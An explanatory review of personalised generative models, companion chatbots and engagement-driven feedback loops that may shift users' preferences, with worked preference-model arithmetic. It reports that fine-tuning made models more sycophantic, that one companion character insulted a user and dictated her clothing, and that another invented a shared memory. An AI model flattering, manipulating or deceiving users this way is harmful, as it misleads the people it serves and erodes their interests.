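# Personalised generative models and their effect on what users want

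## From recommending content to generating it for one person

A personalised generative model produces text, images, video or a character's behaviour adapted to one identified user. It infers what that user wants from ratings, choices, conversation and stored memories. Examples include general assistants with a memory, a few experimental image generators that use only a person's past ratings, and companion apps, where people chat with an artificial friend, mentor or partner. In all of them, the person who supplies the data also receives the output. If the output changes what that person wants, their later data change too, and the model adapts to the new preferences.

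*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition of a personalised language model as one aligned with an individual's preferences, values or background knowledge by learning from that individual's feedback. No large public chatbot worked that way at the time. Two years later, *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) described a range of working methods. Most of them leave the model's weights (the numbers set in training) unchanged and supply information about the user with each request.

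### One turn of the loop

Lena, an invented user, talks most evenings to a retired sea captain, a character on a companion app. One night she mentions a bad day at work. The model produces a short, gloomy story about a storm, and the captain asks what her manager said. Lena writes back within two minutes and taps a heart. The week before, when the captain gave her a pep talk, she had pressed the button for a different reply.

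The app records how users respond to the replies it generates. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the signals Meta tried for its characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger: whether the user continues within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumb up or down, and a written comment. Chai Research, which makes companion chatbots, also counted requests to regenerate a reply (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*).

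How a system uses the record depends on its design. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses the user's follow-up message to score its previous reply. It then uses the score to adjust two lists of numbers that represent the user, one for the current session and one that persists. Another component extracts short notes about preferences and adds them to a memory, and the system puts the most relevant notes into the prompt for the next reply. If Lena's note reads "likes sad sea stories when upset", the captain might open with a story about a shipwreck the following evening.

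Meta's loop was slower and covered all users at once. Nie and colleagues trained a shared model through fifteen versions, with trained annotators' choices as the main reward and users' signals in a supporting role. Of the signals they tried, they ended up using only two to help select training examples: whether the user kept talking, and the thumbs up. Lena's heart reaction would not have affected the selection. Her quick reply could have counted, as one signal among millions, towards the next version that all users shared. A product could run both kinds of feedback loop together. In each, outputs affect users, users' responses become data, and the data change later outputs.

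### What changes when the system makes the item

Feedback loops of this kind existed before generative models. A recommender system, such as the software that fills a video site's home page, also learns from clicks and influences what people see next, but it chooses from a catalogue. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes the usual industrial arrangement as a cascade of scoring models, in which early stages cut a very large catalogue down to a shortlist and later stages score the shortlist more carefully.

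The term "generative recommendation" is confusing here. Engineers now use it for a newer design in which a single model generates the identifier of the item to show, piece by piece. The item itself, such as a video, already exists.

Generative systems can create new items instead of choosing from existing ones. *Generation Meets Recommendation* (2018) proposed designs for new products with traits predicted to please different groups of buyers. *Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (Patron, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates an image for one person, using that person's identity and a desired rating rather than a written request. Patron and colleagues built it using ratings that 210 paid workers had given to 40,988 photographs. The workers never rated the generated images, so the results rely on a second model, trained to predict which ones each worker would have liked.

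A catalogue has a limited number of items on any subject, but a generative model can keep making more. Someone who has watched every documentary about lighthouses has to watch something else or stop, so scarcity forces a little variety on users whatever the ranking algorithm does. *Zahir* (Advadnoun, 2024) describes first-hand a loop without that limit. Advadnoun rated photographs, generated images from the ratings, rated those images and fed the new ratings back in, and the output quickly narrowed to a range of images Advadnoun found compelling. This is one person judging their own taste, so it shows that such a loop can work but is weak evidence of how it affects people.

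Generated items can also fit the user more closely. A recommender finds the nearest match for one viewer among films made for many. The captain can mention Lena's manager by name, keep to the sentence length she likes and leave out the subject she avoids.

A generated item can also respond to its user. Viewers have long formed one-sided attachments, which psychologists call parasocial, to television presenters and fictional characters. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI companion differs because it responds. Lena's story is unfinished when it reaches her, and her objections change its ending. She also reveals far more than a click would, because she explains what she did and didn't like.

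### Preferences, signals and reward models

Economists usually use "preference" to mean an ordering over options, which they infer from choices. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, define it more widely, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking something. They criticise researchers for also using the term for moods and beliefs about the world. To understand the feedback loop, it helps to distinguish Lena's preference, meaning what she wants, from what the app can detect.

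A preference signal is anything a system records and treats as evidence of what a user wants. Some signals are stated, as when Lena types "no more pep talks". Others are revealed through behaviour and need interpretation. Lena may reply because the story moved her, or because the captain ended on a question and it felt rude to leave. In the simplest labelling scheme that Irvine and colleagues used, any reply marks the chatbot's previous message as engaging, even if the reply is a complaint.

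Engagement means measured use, such as conversation length, time spent and return visits. Irvine and colleagues tracked the average number of user messages per session and the share of users still active a given number of days after their first conversation. Nie and colleagues split engagement into breadth, the average share of periods in a one-week test during which a user was active, and depth, the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. None of these measures records whether users, on reflection, are glad they spent their time that way.

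To train a model on signals from users, developers fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how much a user would approve of an output. The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Developers typically start with a language model that already follows instructions fairly well. They collect comparisons in which a person picks the better of two replies, fit a reward model to those picks, and then adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher predicted reward. They use comparisons, which Lambert describes as a proxy, because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply.

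The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> be the scores of two replies. The probability that a user prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores the storm story 1.5 and the pep talk 0.5. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that Lena would pick the story 73 times in 100. A difference of 2 would give a probability of 0.88, and equal scores would give 0.5. Training compares these predictions with actual picks. If Lena picks the story, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If she picks the pep talk, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training changes the scores more.

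Lambert notes that only the difference between the two scores matters, because adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that Lena liked either reply. She may have found both dreary and one slightly less so.

The formula also assumes that people's preferences are more consistent than they are. *Lecture 8*, on the website of Lambert's book, lists ways in which real preferences violate the assumptions behind a single score: they depend on context and framing, can be circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), have several dimensions, and change during and after labelling. Differences between people are a further problem for a shared score. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project to train an AI companion, notes that one user may find a reply empathetic while another finds it intrusive.

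For a loop that runs for months, drift matters most. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test built from generated user histories, writes the reward as *R*(*x*, *r*; *u*<sub>t</sub>), where *x* is the conversation so far, *r* the reply and *u*<sub>t</sub> the user's state at time *t*. The model never observes *u*<sub>t</sub>, so it has to infer it from past conversations. If Lena's state has changed but the score still uses the old one, the model ranks replies by preferences she no longer has.

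### Four reasons a fit can improve

Six months later, Lena replies to nearly everything the captain says, and the app's average approval has risen. There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

**The model's estimate of the user has improved.** Lena always liked sad sea stories, but the app had no way to detect this in January. Her preference hasn't changed, and the app's estimate now matches it, which is the purpose of personalisation.

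**Dissatisfied users have left.** This cannot explain Lena's own record, but it can explain the app's average. Say 60 of 100 users approve of 90% of replies and the other 40 approve of 30%. Average approval is 66%. If 30 of the unhappy 40 delete the app, the average rises to 81%, although neither the model nor anyone's taste has changed. The depth measure above has the same problem, because it excludes users who stop altogether. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a recommender that started with 1,000 users, split almost evenly between two groups, and let those who received no recommendation leave. One group shrank to 8.9% of the total, and the users who remained were the interested ones.

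Departures can also push an average down. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a platform where new users arrive each period and others quit. In one example, a new algorithm serves a small segment much better and a large segment slightly worse. By Ma's formulas, average quality is 0.625 before the change and about 0.637 just after it. As the mix of users then shifts under the same algorithm, the average settles near 0.611, so a short test would have favoured a change that lowered average quality in the long run.

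**Users have learned how to ask.** Lena now types "storm story, no advice". In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much this kind of skill can contribute. They gave 1,893 people at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture with an image generator, randomly assigning each person to an older or a newer model. People with the newer model got closer to the target. When the researchers ran prompts written for the older model through the newer one, they got only 51% of that improvement. The other 49% came from people changing how they wrote their prompts. The researchers had set the target, so a change in what participants wanted cannot explain the result.

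Some of what users learn is how to adapt to the model's habits. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) found that users of the image generator Midjourney added more "magic words" as a session went on, which contribute no content but seem to suit the model. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports behavioural evidence that users also alter their choices to influence what a recommendation algorithm shows them later. A click may therefore reflect what a user wants to see in future and be a poor guide to what they enjoy now.

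**Users' preferences have changed.** Only this kind of change is a preference shift. In January Lena would have chosen a comedy over a shipwreck story, and now she wouldn't, on the app or off it.

These can look identical in the app's data, with more replies, more hearts and fewer regenerations. Ashton and Franklin point out that when a recommender retrains repeatedly, it becomes hard to know whether the system has learned about its users, whether the users have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Distinguishing a preference shift from the other explanations takes data that the feedback loop does not ordinarily produce. Researchers would have to follow the same people, including those who quit, and offer them the same choices before and after a period of use. Those choices would have to come from outside the app and require no skill at prompting.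 Researchers would also need a comparison group, because Lena's job, rather than the captain, may have made her gloomier.

### The question and the evidence on it

Researchers have used three approaches to study where a model and a person end up when the model adapts to the person and the person responds, and how much of any change in what the person wants the model causes. A result from one approach does not automatically apply to another.

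Formal models are sets of equations from which researchers prove consequences. For example, in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022), Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues assume that dissatisfied users may leave for good, and derive a learning algorithm that performs well when there are two types of user. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) surveys many such models. The proofs are certain given the assumptions, but they don't establish whether people behave as assumed.

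Some studies use simulated users instead of people. The researcher can then look up a user's true preference at any moment, which nobody can do with a real person like Lena, but the researcher also wrote the rule by which that preference changes. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gave each simulated user a satisfaction level that starts at 1, and a chance of leaving once it falls below a threshold. When the recommendations were random, all 1,000 users had left after about 80 recommendations, a figure that reflects the simulation's settings.

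Studies of real people lose participants over time. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned participants to a chatbot or a control group for 21 days, and 155 of 183 finished. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year, without random assignment, and 439 of 1,182 returned for the second survey. Of those who did, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The study corrects statistically for the people who didn't return, but such corrections rest on assumptions. Hwang and colleagues had the same problem within four weeks. Participants who engaged less with their chatbot were more likely to drop out, which may have made attachment look stronger than it was.

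## Fitting a generative model to one person

A developer fitting a model to Lena must first choose which preference signals to collect from her. Six are common, and they differ in what they show and in how much of each an ordinary user will supply.

| Signal | What it shows | What it misses | How much a user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two outputs | Which one the user likes better | Whether either was any good, and why the user chose it | A few when asked, at roughly 15 to 25 seconds each |
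| Rating | Roughly how good one output seemed | People use the same scale differently | One tap, when the user bothers |
| Edit | Exactly what the user would change | Faults that were too much trouble to fix | Few, because rewriting is work |
| Time spent | What held the user's attention | Whether the user was glad of it | A constant stream, with no effort |
| Intake survey | Broad facts and tastes before any use | Whatever the form didn't ask, and later changes | One form |
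| Written wish | Reasons and limits in the user's own words | Tastes the user can't put into words | A sentence or two |

A person's preferences can look different depending on which signal is used to measure them. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models side by side, without being told which was which. Participants then ranked the models, rated each from 0 to 100 and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The researchers also logged which model each person wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. Ratings and prices gave the same favourite in 72% of cases. Explicit judgements and logged behaviour agreed in only about 30 to 39% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. A system that learned from the length of Lena's messages could therefore build a quite different captain from one that learned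 from her ratings, which matters once a company trains for engagement.

Explicit judgements are noisy too. The model a participant rated highest was the one they ranked first in only 69% of cases.

The strength of people's ratings is also hard to compare, because people use the scale differently. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. Participants could mark a screen as "better" or "much better". One person used "much better" for under 1% of pairs and another for 94%. Many fitting methods therefore record only which option a person preferred. These preferences do seem to reflect something steady in each person. Thirteen participants later revisited 106 of the most divisive pairs, with their earlier choices in view, and kept 93% of those choices. Participants agreed with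 each other on only 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so there is individual taste for a model to learn.

People can describe what they want with little effort, but they don't always choose in line with what they wrote. Peng and colleagues asked 12 new users to describe the interfaces they liked, and the median answer was 28 words long. Some who asked for minimal screens picked denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier. Lena might likewise write "no advice" when she means "no advice about work".

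When users edit an output, they create a comparison for the developer. If Lena could delete the captain's last line of advice, the developer would have two versions that differ only in that line and would know which she preferred. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which comments, sketches and direct changes to a design trained interface generators better than rankings alone. However, edits can mix taste with correction, and fixing a wrong date reveals nothing about a user's taste in style.

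People also care how a system learns about them. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues gave methods that use their explicit judgements a mean acceptability rating of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from information such as chat history or psychological traits.

### What one choice teaches

Several of the methods below turn choices into numbers in the same way. Suppose the app scores every story on two features, sadness and amount of advice, and represents Lena by two weights, *w*, one for each feature. A story's score for Lena is the weighted sum of its features. Let Δ be the features of the story she chose minus the features of the one she rejected. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability of her choice as

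$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\Delta}}$$

The app knows nothing about Lena at first, so her weights are (0, 0) and it predicts every choice at 50%. She picks the storm story over the pep talk. The storm story is sadder by 1 and contains less advice by 0.5, so Δ = (1, −0.5). Training moves the weights in the direction that makes the observed choice more probable, and the size of the move depends on how unexpected the choice was. With a step size of 1,

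$$w_{\text{new}} = w + (1-p)\,\Delta = (0,0) + 0.5\times(1,-0.5) = (0.5,-0.25)$$

Now *w*·Δ = 0.5 × 1 + (−0.25) × (−0.5) = 0.625, and the predicted chance that Lena makes the same choice again rises from 50% to about 65%. If she does, the next step is smaller because the predicted chance was already higher, and the prediction rises to about 74%.

Repeating the same question can't show whether Lena picked the storm story because it was sad or because it left out the advice, since every answer moves the two weights along the same line. A better second question offers a story that is a little sadder than the other and contains much more advice, a difference of (0.5, 1). Under the current weights, she has exactly a 50% chance of picking it. If she does, her weights become (0.75, 0.25), those of someone who likes sadness and doesn't mind advice. If she rejects it, they become (0.25, −0.75), those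 of someone who cares more about avoiding advice than about sadness.

Statisticians measure the value of such a question with Fisher information. For one comparison it is *p*(1 − *p*)ΔΔᵀ, a small table of numbers recording how much the answer would reveal about each combination of weights. It is largest when the prediction is near 50%, and a good set of questions spreads it over combinations that earlier questions left untested. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, more of this information puts a tighter limit on the error in the estimated weights. It also presents an algorithm that chooses a whole set of image comparisons to maximise the information. In one test with simulated users, a language model picked among four images to match a style such as "noir" or "watercolor".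 The fitted weights predicted about 60% of its later picks, where guessing would get 25%. With fewer training sessions, accuracy held up when the algorithm chose the comparisons but fell when they were chosen at random. Real users get tired and change their minds, so the algorithm may save them fewer comparisons.

Peng and colleagues' system represents a new user as a mixture of the earlier users who judged the 600 pairs, beginning with equal shares. Suppose there were only two earlier users, Ana and Ben. If both would choose the left-hand screen 90% of the time on a question, the new user's answer doesn't help determine which of them the new user resembles. But if Ana would choose left 90% of the time and Ben 20%, Ana's share rises from 50% to 82% when the new user chooses left, and falls to 11% when they choose right. The system always presents the question expected to reduce uncertainty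 the most, and eight such questions take two to three minutes.

Those eight answers improved the system's predictions surprisingly little. It correctly predicted 61.1% of a new person's choices from the earlier users alone, and 62.1% once it had the person's eight answers. It did better in a live test with the 12 new users, where a language model wrote 16 versions of each screen and the system picked one. Its picks won 60% of their comparisons with those of rival methods, while a language-model judge that picked from the same versions using the user's written wishes won 51%. But no rival method ranked the screens by the earlier users' pooled taste alone, so the live test cannot show how much the eight answers contributed.

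### Fitting a language model

The lightest method stores text about the user, such as a profile or a set of memories, and puts it in the prompt. It needs no training and works with any model, but the model has to process the added text with every request. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this method by placing a user's raw record, a few earlier prompts with preferred and rejected replies, in front of each new request. The record came to about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On a test of scientific explanations for readers at five levels of education, the language model GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the personalised replies over ordinary ones in 49% of cases, so the extra text brought no benefit. On a role-play test the figure was 35%, so the record made the replies worse.

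**A written summary.** POPI, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, stores a short description of the user. One shared model reads the record and writes the summary, and another reads the summary and writes the replies. The hard part is training the first model to write summaries that help. The researchers score a reply *y* to a prompt *x*, given a summary *z*, as

$$r(x,y,z) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x,z)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

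Here π is the probability that the model gives the reply when it has the summary, π<sub>0</sub> is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it without a summary, and β is a constant. They put the scores of the preferred and rejected replies into the Bradley–Terry formula. A summary does well if it raises the probability of the preferred reply more than that of the rejected one. This scoring method comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model without a separate reward model. For each record, the first model writes eight candidate summaries, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely.

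Training shortened the average summary in the explanation test from 536 tokens to 53, although it didn't penalise length. One summary, for a reader with a child's profile, specified "child-centric language and simple definitions". With these summaries, the share of comparisons won against ordinary replies rose to 64%. Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain, since untrained summaries cut to 79 tokens won only 48%. The trained summaries also worked with eight models not used in training, winning an average of 71% of comparisons for explanations but only 53% for role-play. Training takes a lot of computation, with 2,500 rounds of reinforcement learning for each of these tests, but a new user then needs only one summary. The summary is plain text, so Lena could read and correct hers.

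**A user vector.** A vector is a list of numbers, like Lena's two weights. In the reward-model version of this method, a shared model gives each reply several component scores, and the user's vector determines how much each score counts. The developer stores only the vector for each user, and fitting it to a new user is a small calculation. But the vector can't be used with a different model, so a company that replaces its reward model has to fit every user again.

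A vector can also go directly into the language model. Kirk and colleagues represented each participant by a set of weights over shared components. The weighted mixture forms ten artificial tokens that don't correspond to words, and the system places them before the prompt. They trained the components, each person's weights and the language model together, using the DPO formula with a user's identity in place of the summary. They also trained a generic vector for new users.

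One way to fit a large model to one person is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, and a LoRA of rank 8 adds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. That is little to store for one user, but a model has many such matrices, and the company has to train an adapter for each user, store it and load it whenever that user sends a message.

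Too little data is often a bigger obstacle than storage. Peng and colleagues trained adapters for a model that scores screens, using eight choices per user. The adapted models predicted 58.9% of later choices, while their own method predicted 61.1% without any personal data.

**Adjustment while generating.** Here the language model's weights never change. The developer stores a personal reward model, which may be just a vector, and uses it to steer each reply. The simplest version generates several replies and shows the one with the highest score, as in the live test with 16 versions of each screen, so the computing bill grows with the number of candidates. A finer version changes the probability of each reply directly:

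$$\pi_u(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the captain would normally give a pep talk 60% of the time and tell the storm story 40% of the time, and Lena's reward model scores the storm story 1 point higher. With β = 1, the storm story's probability rises to 64%, and with β = 0.5 it rises to 83%. A developer can therefore make the captain more or less accommodating by changing β. Because there are too many possible replies to list, practical systems approximate the formula token by token, which slows the reply down.

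### Fitting an image generator

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. It can't readily infer a person's taste from their history, so developers have to supply that taste in another form.

PAT, the method Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) present in *Personalize at Test Time*, uses weights like Lena's. In a small trial, they combined five existing scoring models, for qualities such as colourfulness and match to the prompt, and tried to recover the tastes of five invented users. The fitted combinations predicted about 90% of choices, compared with 77% to 82% for the best single scoring model.

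For real users, the researchers built the features from data. A vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, labelled 50,000 images for about 512 attributes, such as art style and mood. A neural network compressed the labels into 50 dimensions, and they trained a scorer for each. Each user is then represented by 50 weights, fitted to their past choices between pairs of images. For users who have made few choices, PAT can split the weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, with a penalty that keeps the deviation small unless the user's choices support a larger one.

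Bai and colleagues tested the weights on 631 people from a public collection of choices between generated images, holding back 50 choices per person. Personal weights were 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more accurate than a single shared set, depending on how much data each person had given. For people with 31 to 60 training pairs, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 77.1%. Because real people made these choices, this is some of the better evidence that a shared model misses something about individual taste.

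PAT keeps the generator fixed and adjusts the starting noise 30 times in search of a high-scoring image. Each personalised image therefore takes at least 30 times as much computing as an ordinary one. Users never saw the images; the language model GPT-5.5 judged them using a profile it had built from each user's recorded choices. It chose the personalised image over an ordinary one in 63.0% of comparisons. When personalisation was done by adding a written profile to the prompt, the figure was 55.7%.

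REBECA, the system by Patron and colleagues, learns users' preferences during training, then generates images from a user's identity and a desired rating. All users share one adapter, and each has a learned vector. The adapter produces a numerical description of a picture the user should like, and a standard image generator turns that description into an image. Training took under ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, though the researchers kept only users who had liked at least 100 photographs.

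REBECA also has a setting, ω, for how strongly it personalises. At each step the system predicts the noise twice, once for this user and once for nobody in particular, and combines the predictions:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = (1+\omega)\,\varepsilon_{\text{user}} - \omega\,\varepsilon_{\text{generic}}$$

Raising ω exaggerates whatever distinguishes this user from everyone else and makes the images less varied. Predicted approval rose until ω reached about 10, then levelled off. To check that the images were personal, Patron and colleagues shuffled them among users. Predicted approval was almost six standard deviations higher when users received their own images. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that users would notice much difference. The predictor uses the same image encoder as the generator, so both may miss the same features of an image.

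Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ImageGem*, start from adapters that people have already made. They collected 242,000 LoRAs and about 5 million images from Civitai, a site where users share image models. If each adapter is a point in a space of weights, then similar styles should lie near one another. The researchers simplified thousands of adapters so that they could compare them, then trained a classifier to separate those a user would like from those they wouldn't. The direction that crosses the boundary, *v*, represents the user's taste, and personalising an adapter θ means moving it along that line:

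$$\theta_{\text{edit}} = \theta + \alpha v$$

A larger α gives a stronger edit. Each user needs one stored direction, and the image model needs no retraining. Most users have never said which adapters they like, so Guo and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the user's typical images and counted an adapter as liked if its sample pictures matched the description. They tried personal edits on only a few users and had software rank the results.

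*PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) conditions the generator on a small history of pictures the user liked and disliked. The researchers trained a vision-language model to predict whether a user would like a new image. They found that its middle layers best distinguished one user from another, while its top layers best distinguished what a user liked from what they disliked. PrefGen feeds signals from both sets of layers to the generator, along with one picture the user liked. The system needs no separate training for a new user, and an app could keep the fit current by supplying only recent pictures.

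The system seems to rely heavily on that one liked picture. When Mo and colleagues replaced it with another user's, a measure of stylistic similarity to the user's liked images fell from 59.2 to 53.3. Replacing the signal meant to represent stable personal taste lowered it only to 59.0. The system may be copying the example's style more than inferring the person's taste. Most of its training data came from about 50,000 simulated users. In a human test, 15 design experts preferred its images to those of each rival at least 63% of the time, but they were judging whether the images suited somebody else.

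### Whether people prefer the result

Most of these studies used software to judge how well an output suited someone. Kirk and colleagues tested how well a simulated user can stand in for a real one. They gave GPT-4o a participant's profile and the conversations that person had just had with the four models, and it picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time. When GPT-4o held its own conversations in the participant's place, the figure was 32%. Averaged over all participants, its rankings still came close to the human ones. A simulated judge may therefore be good enough to compare two methods but a poor check on whether an output suits a particular person.

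The human part of the experiment compared four ways of building the model. In an earlier study in 2023, all the participants had filled in a profile, described how they wanted AI to behave and rated replies from various models. Two years later they tried an ordinary model, a model with their profile in its prompt, a model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings, and a model fine-tuned with a vector for each person. They talked to all four about a subject of their choice, something they valued, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing.

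| Model | Share choosing its first reply | Rating (0–100) compared with ordinary model | Weekly price compared with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a personal vector | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | – | – |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

People preferred both fine-tuned models to the ordinary model and the one with a personalised prompt. But about three quarters of the gain in ratings came from learning what people in general liked. The personal vector added another 1.5 points out of 100, and participants' final rankings didn't clearly favour either fine-tuned model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may share more preferences than expected. They also suggest that people may return to similar topics in a similar style, so the pooled model could already infer some individual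 taste from the wording of a request.

The poor result for prompting should be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers used models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and didn't optimise the prompts. Longer replies were also more likely to be chosen, with 57% higher odds for every extra 100 characters. First replies averaged 262 characters with a profile in the prompt, 306 from the ordinary model and about 355 after fine-tuning. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the penalty for prompting was no longer statistically significant in choices and rankings, while the model with a personal vector kept its lead over the ordinary one. Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, so part of what people preferred may not have been good for them.

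*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) points to a similar conclusion. Human annotators first picked out which facts about a user were relevant to a request. Five language models then wrote replies using those facts, and three annotators compared them with generic replies. Even for recent models the benefit was marginal, and some open models did worse with the facts than without them. Since even relevant facts helped so little, learning more about Lena might not improve the captain much.

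This result may differ from the 5.5 to 7.9 points that PAT gained from personal weights because the studies measured different things. PAT predicted which of two existing images a person had chosen, and predicting a choice is easier than producing something the person will like better. Taste in pictures may also vary more between people than taste in explanations or advice.

### When the person changes

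Fitting one set of weights to a person's whole history assumes that their preferences stay the same. Chen and colleagues explicitly treat a user's core preferences as relatively stable, which allows their system to infer them once and reuse them. PAT also fits one set of weights per person, regardless of when they made each choice, and tests it on other choices from the same history. Its accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well weights fitted to January's choices would predict June's. Patron and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

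Some evidence supports the assumption. Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Just under half made edits, mostly small. The fine-tuned models also did well with ratings that were two years old. However, showing people their own words and asking whether they still agree encourages them to say yes, and a general wish for honest answers is likely to outlast an interest in a particular subject, such as shipwrecks. The share of participants who asked for personalised guidance also rose from 42% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, while the share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%. The study cannot show whether using the models led more people to want personalised guidance.

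When preferences change, a simple fit averages the old ones with the new. Suppose Lena chose sad stories over comedies in 90 of 100 comparisons last winter, and in 30 of 100 this summer. A Bradley–Terry fit to all 200 choices predicts that she will pick the sad story 60% of the time, which was true in neither season. The estimated difference in score is 0.4, compared with 2.2 from the winter data alone and −0.8 from the summer data. The fit makes Lena seem nearly indifferent, when she in fact had a strong preference and then reversed it. More winter data would make the estimate more precise but move it further from what she wants now.

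Giving recent choices more weight helps, but it makes the estimate noisier. If the app uses only Lena's last 20 choices, her winter choices soon drop out, but the standard error is about 10 percentage points, compared with under 5 for 100 choices. A run of bad days could then look like a change of taste. A written summary has the opposite problem. It doesn't change until somebody runs the summariser again, so in June the app could still be giving Lena the captain from January.

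Faster updating also tracks changes in Lena's preferences that the captain helped to cause. The update uses only her choice and the features of the two stories, so a change in her preferences moves her weights exactly as the late discovery of an old taste would.

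## Building companions, characters and feeds from a fitted model

A fitted language model can write replies that suit Lena, but it takes several more parts to make a sea captain who talks to her every evening. A companion app adds a character, a memory and usually a face or a voice. It also needs a way of choosing among possible replies, and a policy on when to speak first and what to do when she leaves. Apps differ, but control over these parts typically divides like this:

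| Part | User's choices | Operator's choices | Learned from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written persona | Name, history and temperament, or a ready-made character | Default characters and content rules | How the model fills gaps in the description |
| Memory store | What to tell the app, and sometimes what to delete | What to keep, and how much to put in each prompt | Which details are worth noting |
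| Voice and image | Look and voice, from the options on offer | The options, their price and the limits on explicit images | How a description becomes a picture or speech |
| Reward model | None directly | Which preference signals count as success | The score of each reply |
| First messages | Whether to allow notifications | When and how often to send them | Their wording |
| Reaction to a goodbye | When to leave | Any rule about holding on or letting go | The wording, where no rule applies |

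### Persona, memory and appearance

A persona is usually text that the system places before the conversation, and the language model then writes in that character. Irvine and colleagues use "chatbot" for the trained model and "character" for that model with a prompt describing whom to play, so one chatbot can play any number of characters.

Users may talk to a persona that someone else wrote. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion when they were 18 to 25. One woman had picked a user-made character taken from a book she didn't know. The character seemed a gentleman at first, but later insulted her and told her what to wear. In the book he had a mental illness, so the app may have been following a description she had never read.

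The memory store keeps the model's picture of the user current, and in a companion it can also come across as affection. One participant said her companion would mention small details from days earlier, which made her feel he had really remembered them. Another grew fonder of hers as the app learned more about her. People tend to confide more in someone who remembers what they say, so a good memory may also produce more preference signals.

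A companion can create this effect without a real memory. One participant, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photograph of the place. It recommended a nearby restaurant and said it had eaten there with colleagues. She felt less lonely, even though she knew it had made this up from its persona.

Some users care as much about a companion's appearance as its conversation. One man chose the app Nomi over its rival Replika for its lifelike photographs. Another had decided to leave an app called Kindroid, but its characters' moving faces drew him back.

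Six of the 16 participants had their relationship with a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, rather than a companion app. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, a report from a Stanford workshop co-organised with Anthropic, therefore calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". The user's messages and the assistant's memory can build a romantic persona even if the assistant's operator never wrote one.

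### What Chai's reward model learned to favour

Users never see the reward model, and operators rarely describe theirs. An early exception is Chai Research, which described its 2023 experiment in unusual detail. Its chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which Irvine and colleagues trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. For the reward model, they trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, to predict whether a reply would engage the user. They used 50 million partial conversations from the app, labelled automatically according to what users did next.

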